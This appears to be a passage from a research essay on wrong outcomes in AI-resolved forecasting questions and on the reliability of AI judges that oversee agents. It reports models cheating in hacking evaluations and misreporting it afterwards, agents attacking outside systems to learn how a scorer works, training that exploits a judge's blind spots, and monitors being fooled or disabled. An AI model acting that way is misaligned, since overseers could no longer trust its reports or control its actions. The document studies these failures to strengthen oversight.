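The third result comes from Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published in March 2026. Mantic, a forecasting company, trained the model on questions from August 2024 to December 2025 but tested it on a tournament from the second quarter of 2025. None of the test questions were in the training set, but the model could have learned facts from later training questions that helped it on the test. The post does not describe a safeguard against this.

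*AlphaBet* is the exception to the pattern of gains. It trained GLM-4.5-Air with Chandak and colleagues' recipe, which uses news-based questions. The model's score became slightly worse on Polymarket events and improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on another benchmark, FutureX (lower is better). Both changes were small enough to be chance. Training on 1,028 Polymarket events with *AlphaBet*'s own method did much better, reaching 0.626 on Polymarket and 0.528 on FutureX. Wrong answers in the news-based questions may not explain the difference, because *AlphaBet*'s method also trained the model to search for evidence at several dates, while the other recipe supplied fixed articles. After training on fixed articles, the model made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before.

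None of these studies appears to report a human check of how many training outcomes were wrong. The closest figure comes from Chandak and colleagues, who gave Qwen3-32B each question with its source article and found that its answer matched the recorded one 95% of the time. In the other 5%, the error could be Qwen3-32B's or that of the model that produced the recorded answer. The check also can't detect a mistake in the article or a misreading that both models share.

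Open-ended questions add another source of error, because a model has to judge whether a forecaster's answer means the same as the recorded one. Chandak and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as the judge during training and a Llama model during testing. The two models agreed on about 97% of answers, and a manual check found that each was right at least 95% of the time.

### What more training data can and can't fix

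Research on training models in mathematics and programming suggests that random errors in the reward are often tolerable. If a checker errs at random 5% of the time, a right answer still earns the reward 95% of the time and a wrong one only 5%, so the right answer remains the best choice. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that random errors slowed training but left final performance about the same. A checker that consistently rejected one kind of correct answer had the same effect. When the checker consistently accepted one kind of wrong answer, progress stalled or performance collapsed.

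*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) have opposing titles, but they can both be right. As *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains, they examine different kinds of error. The first study's controlled tests drew new random errors each time the model saw a problem, so no particular mistake persisted. A forecasting question usually has one recorded outcome, so if that outcome is wrong, the same error recurs every time the model sees the question.

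Forecasting differs from mathematics in another way, because the right answer is a probability. With random errors, training pushes the forecast towards r, so with a 5% error rate, a model that should say 99% learns to say about 94%. More data brings it closer to 94%, not 99%. The damage is limited, though. The model still ranks likely events above unlikely ones, and anyone who knows the error rate can recover the true probability:

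q = (r − e) / (1 − 2e)

The choice of reward affects how much a single wrong resolution disrupts training. Turtel and colleagues used a logarithmic score in 2026 and capped forecasts at 99.9%. If the resolver wrongly recorded that an event forecast at 99.9% had not happened, the penalty would be 6.9 points, ten times the penalty for a 50% forecast. Under the Brier score, it would be only four times the penalty for a 50% forecast. Mantic found that training was more stable with the Brier score, perhaps for this reason.

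Errors that depend on the type of question are more harmful, because the model can learn them. Suppose a resolver misses 30% of the events that only an obscure database records. If questions about such events have a true probability of 50%, it will resolve 35% of them as Yes, and the model will learn to forecast 35%. If the same resolver then grades the test, the model will seem to have improved.

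Turtel and colleagues' resolver never saw the forecasts, so a model couldn't earn rewards by persuading it. They argue that the resolver's mistakes therefore only "introduce noise", but those mistakes could still be systematic.

Their results are nevertheless encouraging. The model improved by 0.068 on the Metaculus questions but only by 0.045 on 500 questions that the AI system had generated and resolved. If the model had mainly learned the resolver's tendencies, it should have gained more on the resolver's own questions. However, most Yes/No questions on Metaculus resolve No, so a model that learned to lean too far towards No could gain there too. Separate results for questions that resolved Yes and No would help to rule this out.

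No published study appears to have trained forecasters on deliberately corrupted outcomes. Researchers could start with questions that people had carefully resolved and train three copies of a model: one on the correct outcomes, one on outcomes with 5% flipped at random, and one on outcomes with the same number of errors, all of them obscure events that happened but were recorded as No. Testing all three on correctly resolved questions, including ones about obscure events, would show how much of a resolver's bias a forecaster learns.

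## What the evidence implies for AI judges in oversight

A forecaster trained on automatic resolutions learns from another model's rulings. Outside forecasting, AI developers also use models to check other models. In the simplest oversight pipeline, one AI system answers a question or takes an action, an AI judge checks it, and some cases go to a person. Real pipelines can be longer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes one that starts with automated checks of a model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, two stages of AI investigation, and finally people who respond.

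monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, say that AI judges are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally. Much therefore depends on whether the judges work, and the tests of AI resolvers offer some evidence.

### Grading answers and reviewing reports

One use of AI judges is to grade models during training. A model answers a factual question, a judge compares the answer with a reference, and the grade becomes the reward. For agents, the judge decides whether the agent completed its task. *DigiData* (2025), a project on agents that operate phones, used AI judges to control the quality of its training data and to score the finished agents.

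AI judges can also review an agent's report of its own work. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to delete old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent reports that it deleted only those whose changes were already in the main version. The judge has to find out whether the report is true and whether the request covered everything the agent deleted.

An agent's own account of its behaviour is poor evidence. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute describes its tests in which models had to break into simulated computer systems within set rules. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least sometimes. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules.

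In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated customer support desk, then had a 14-billion-parameter model judge the runs from only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching faultless runs equally often because it was reading the same text. When the same model had to check each step, it flagged all of those faults and none of 100 clean runs. Real agents' records are messier than a scripted support desk's, so this result probably overstates how well step-by-step checking would work elsewhere.

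### What carries over from question resolution

A resolver and an oversight judge both have to decide whether a rule covers what happened. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which an AI judge reviews risky actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in most of the misses the company examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not asked it to overwrite the project's history. As in the dispute over Zelensky's suit, the facts were clear but the wording was hard to interpret.

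A judge also needs suitable verdicts to choose from. The Gemini resolvers arguably had no verdict for questions that deserved annulment. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found a similar fault in a judge that graded an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. The judge graded conversations on intent, brand voice and personalisation, but had no category for losing track of the cart or mishandling a customer's confirmation.

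The judge often recorded such problems anyway. In 220 test conversations, it wrote 114 notes about carts or confirmations and filed 113 of them under brand voice. None of the notes made a conversation fail, and a better model would not have helped, because the pass/fail check ignored the judge's output and responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. In one batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects and the check flagged none.

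Missing evidence also makes judging harder in both settings. If a log doesn't show an agent deleting a backup, that is weak evidence that the agent didn't delete it when the agent could also have used a tool that keeps no log.

### Private records and moving targets

Most events in forecasting questions leave evidence that many people can see. If a resolver rules that the wrong baseball team won, the traders who lost money have the evidence and a reason to object. The only evidence of an AI agent's conduct may be records the agent produced, and often nobody outside the company involved can see them. An error that traders in a prediction market would expose within hours could therefore go unnoticed indefinitely when a judge is assessing an agent's conduct.

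Records that the agent doesn't control are the nearest equivalent to a public source. In one of AISI's tests, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, so AISI didn't have to rely on the model's account to learn that something had happened.

Unlike a football result, the system under review can also adapt to the judge, because a model in training produces more of whatever earns a high grade. Suppose a model can give 20 kinds of wrong answer and the judge mistakenly accepts one of them. If the model starts by giving all 20 equally often, the judge accepts 5% of its wrong answers. Training then rewards the accepted kind, and if the model comes to give only that kind when it is wrong, the judge will accept all its wrong answers, even though the judge hasn't changed.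 So an accuracy figure measured before training can't be relied on afterwards.

Agents can also try to find out how a judge works. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked another company's systems, apparently mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

### Why 95% accuracy can be too low

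Suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A judge catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones:

true alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

The judge raises 590 alarms, of which only 95 (16%) are real, and misses five harmful actions. Its overall accuracy is 95%, lower than the 99% a program would achieve by never flagging anything.

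The same error rates would matter much less for a resolver. If 29% of questions should resolve Yes, as in the set from Bosse and colleagues, a Yes from this judge would be right 89% of the time. Harmful actions are much rarer, so false alarms outnumber correct ones. A benchmark can also average out random mistakes, but in oversight a single missed action can mean a deleted database.

Anthropic has published error rates for a judge in use. In its auto mode, a quick filter that errs towards blocking flags actions for a slower review. The company measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The table applies those rates to the example above.

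| Judge | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example judge | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Anthropic's first stage alone | 93 | 842 | 10% |
| Both stages | 83 | 40 | 68% |

The second stage makes the alarms far more useful but lets ten more harmful actions through. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 78 hours to check the alarms from the first stage alone, and about 10 hours to check those that remain after both stages. The better choice depends on how much damage a missed action can do.

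These results also depend on how common harm is. If 10 actions in 10,000 were harmful, rather than 100, only about 17% of the alarms from Anthropic's full system would be real. The measured miss rate of 17% is uncertain because it comes from a sample of only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also included only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later, so it left out any that nobody noticed.

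### The case for AI judges

Supporters of AI judges can fairly point to the weaknesses of human review. A person cannot carefully read every action of an agent that works for hours, and people who try may soon stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests they see. It also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands without knowing what the study was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced a command's text with something clearly dangerous. The testers refused these commands 13.6% of the time, while the AI judge blocked 89% of them.

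The judge was also more consistent. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the judge's refusal rate did not change.

This is strong evidence that routine human approval is a weak safeguard. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects would. The experiment also shows little about careful experts who review a few selected cases. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to systems in use.

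AI judges can also agree closely with people when the criteria are specific. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests whether phone agents follow a user's preferences, compared its AI judge with human annotators on 100 runs. The judge agreed with the annotators on 95.7% of the individual criteria and 97.0% of the overall results. With 100 runs, the true rate of overall agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 92% to 99%, and only one person annotated each run.

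People sometimes disagree too. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students labelled 931 runs by phone agents as successes or failures, and pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated and equally common, each annotator was wrong about 6% of the time. An AI judge with a 5% error rate might therefore be no worse than one person, but the comparison is inconclusive because the two studies used different tasks.

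The value of the last two arguments, written reasons and referral to people, depends on how a company uses those reasons and referrals. The coffee brand's judge left notes that let Zhang and colleagues trace the failure, which would have been much harder with only a pass or fail result. But the notes gave no protection until someone read them. METR (2026) similarly reports that companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality and could be fooled or disabled.

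### Shared mistakes, manipulation and deference

Critics doubt that a second model provides much of a check on the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge factual claims independently. In the worst results, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, so agreement between two models did not prove a claim true. That rate comes from a test that included pairs of opposite claims, one true and one false, so falsehoods were much more common than harmful actions usually are.

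Using models from different families helped less than one might expect. If two judges each wrongly accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

When Gorbett and colleagues used one method of reading models' internal activity, ρ averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If each judge has an error rate of 10%, using judges from different families would lower the share of false claims both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the same family but halving each judge's error rate would lower it to 2.0%. In the actual tests, mixing families lowered the share from 9.8% to 8.9% with this method but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A developer should probably choose the more accurate judge, even if it comes from the same family.

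Using a different kind of judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to grade work against written criteria, and found that both made nearly all the same confident errors. Some of these may not have been errors, since the human raters might have followed conventions missing from the criteria. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

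Panels can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data. It estimated that together they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel beat every individual judge.

An agent's explanation can also manipulate a judge, just as a false news report can. Anthropic therefore shows its judge only the user's requests and the agent's actions, and removes the agent's own messages and the web pages and files the agent has read. Including the removed text made the judge worse at catching actions that went too far. Without that text, though, the judge sometimes can't tell where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job it is trying to cancel.

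The most serious objection is that if five out of six alarms are false, human reviewers may get used to dismissing them, or may accept whatever the judge recommends. Anthropic's testers saw no recommendation from an AI judge, so the experiment measured inattention rather than deference. It still gives little reason to treat a hurried person as a backup, because the testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the judge let through. Referring cases to people works only if they have the time and evidence to reach their own conclusions.

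### Practices that the evidence supports

A company that relies on an AI judge should have people label a random sample of cases before they see the judge's verdicts. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) is a good example to follow. Three experts independently labelled 100 agent runs without knowing the judge's verdicts, using exactly the information the judge had received. Comparing their labels with the verdicts tests how well the judge interprets its evidence. It can't show whether the evidence was complete, so some audits should also give people the original system records.

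The sample should include cases where every judge agreed, because Kohli's nine judges were right only 90.9% of the time when they all gave the same answer.

Random audits are a poor way to measure rare misses. In the example above, the judge left 9,410 actions unflagged, five of them harmful. A reviewer who checked 300 of these at random would have about a 15% chance of finding a harmful one. Planted test cases are much more efficient, because the company knows the right answers and can include as many cases as it needs. Each faulty case should have a matching clean one to show whether the judge detected the fault or would have flagged the case anyway, since Mohammadi's judge appeared to catch faults that it couldn't see.

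The planted cases also need to vary. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same judge missed from 0.2% to 23% of harmful cases, depending on how the testers had generated them. The test set should therefore include real incidents. It should also include cases that the judge's developers have never seen. The safety company Apollo Research kept such a set when it tested Anthropic's judge. After Anthropic improved the judge, it caught about half of the hidden cases it had previously missed, which suggests that the improvements extended beyond the examples Anthropic knew about.

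An overseer can find some of a judge's errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about opposite claims in separate queries, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A judge that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. A company could likewise ask a judge whether an agent stayed within its permissions and, in a separate query, whether it exceeded them. This check takes only one more query, but a judge that is consistently wrong will pass it.

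Tests should cover the whole pipeline, including whether an alarm reaches someone who can act on it. Companies can also plant test cases in the human reviewers' queue, much as Anthropic did with its testers. If the reviewers start approving the planted cases, the company should send them fewer cases or hire more reviewers, rather than count their approval as a safeguard.
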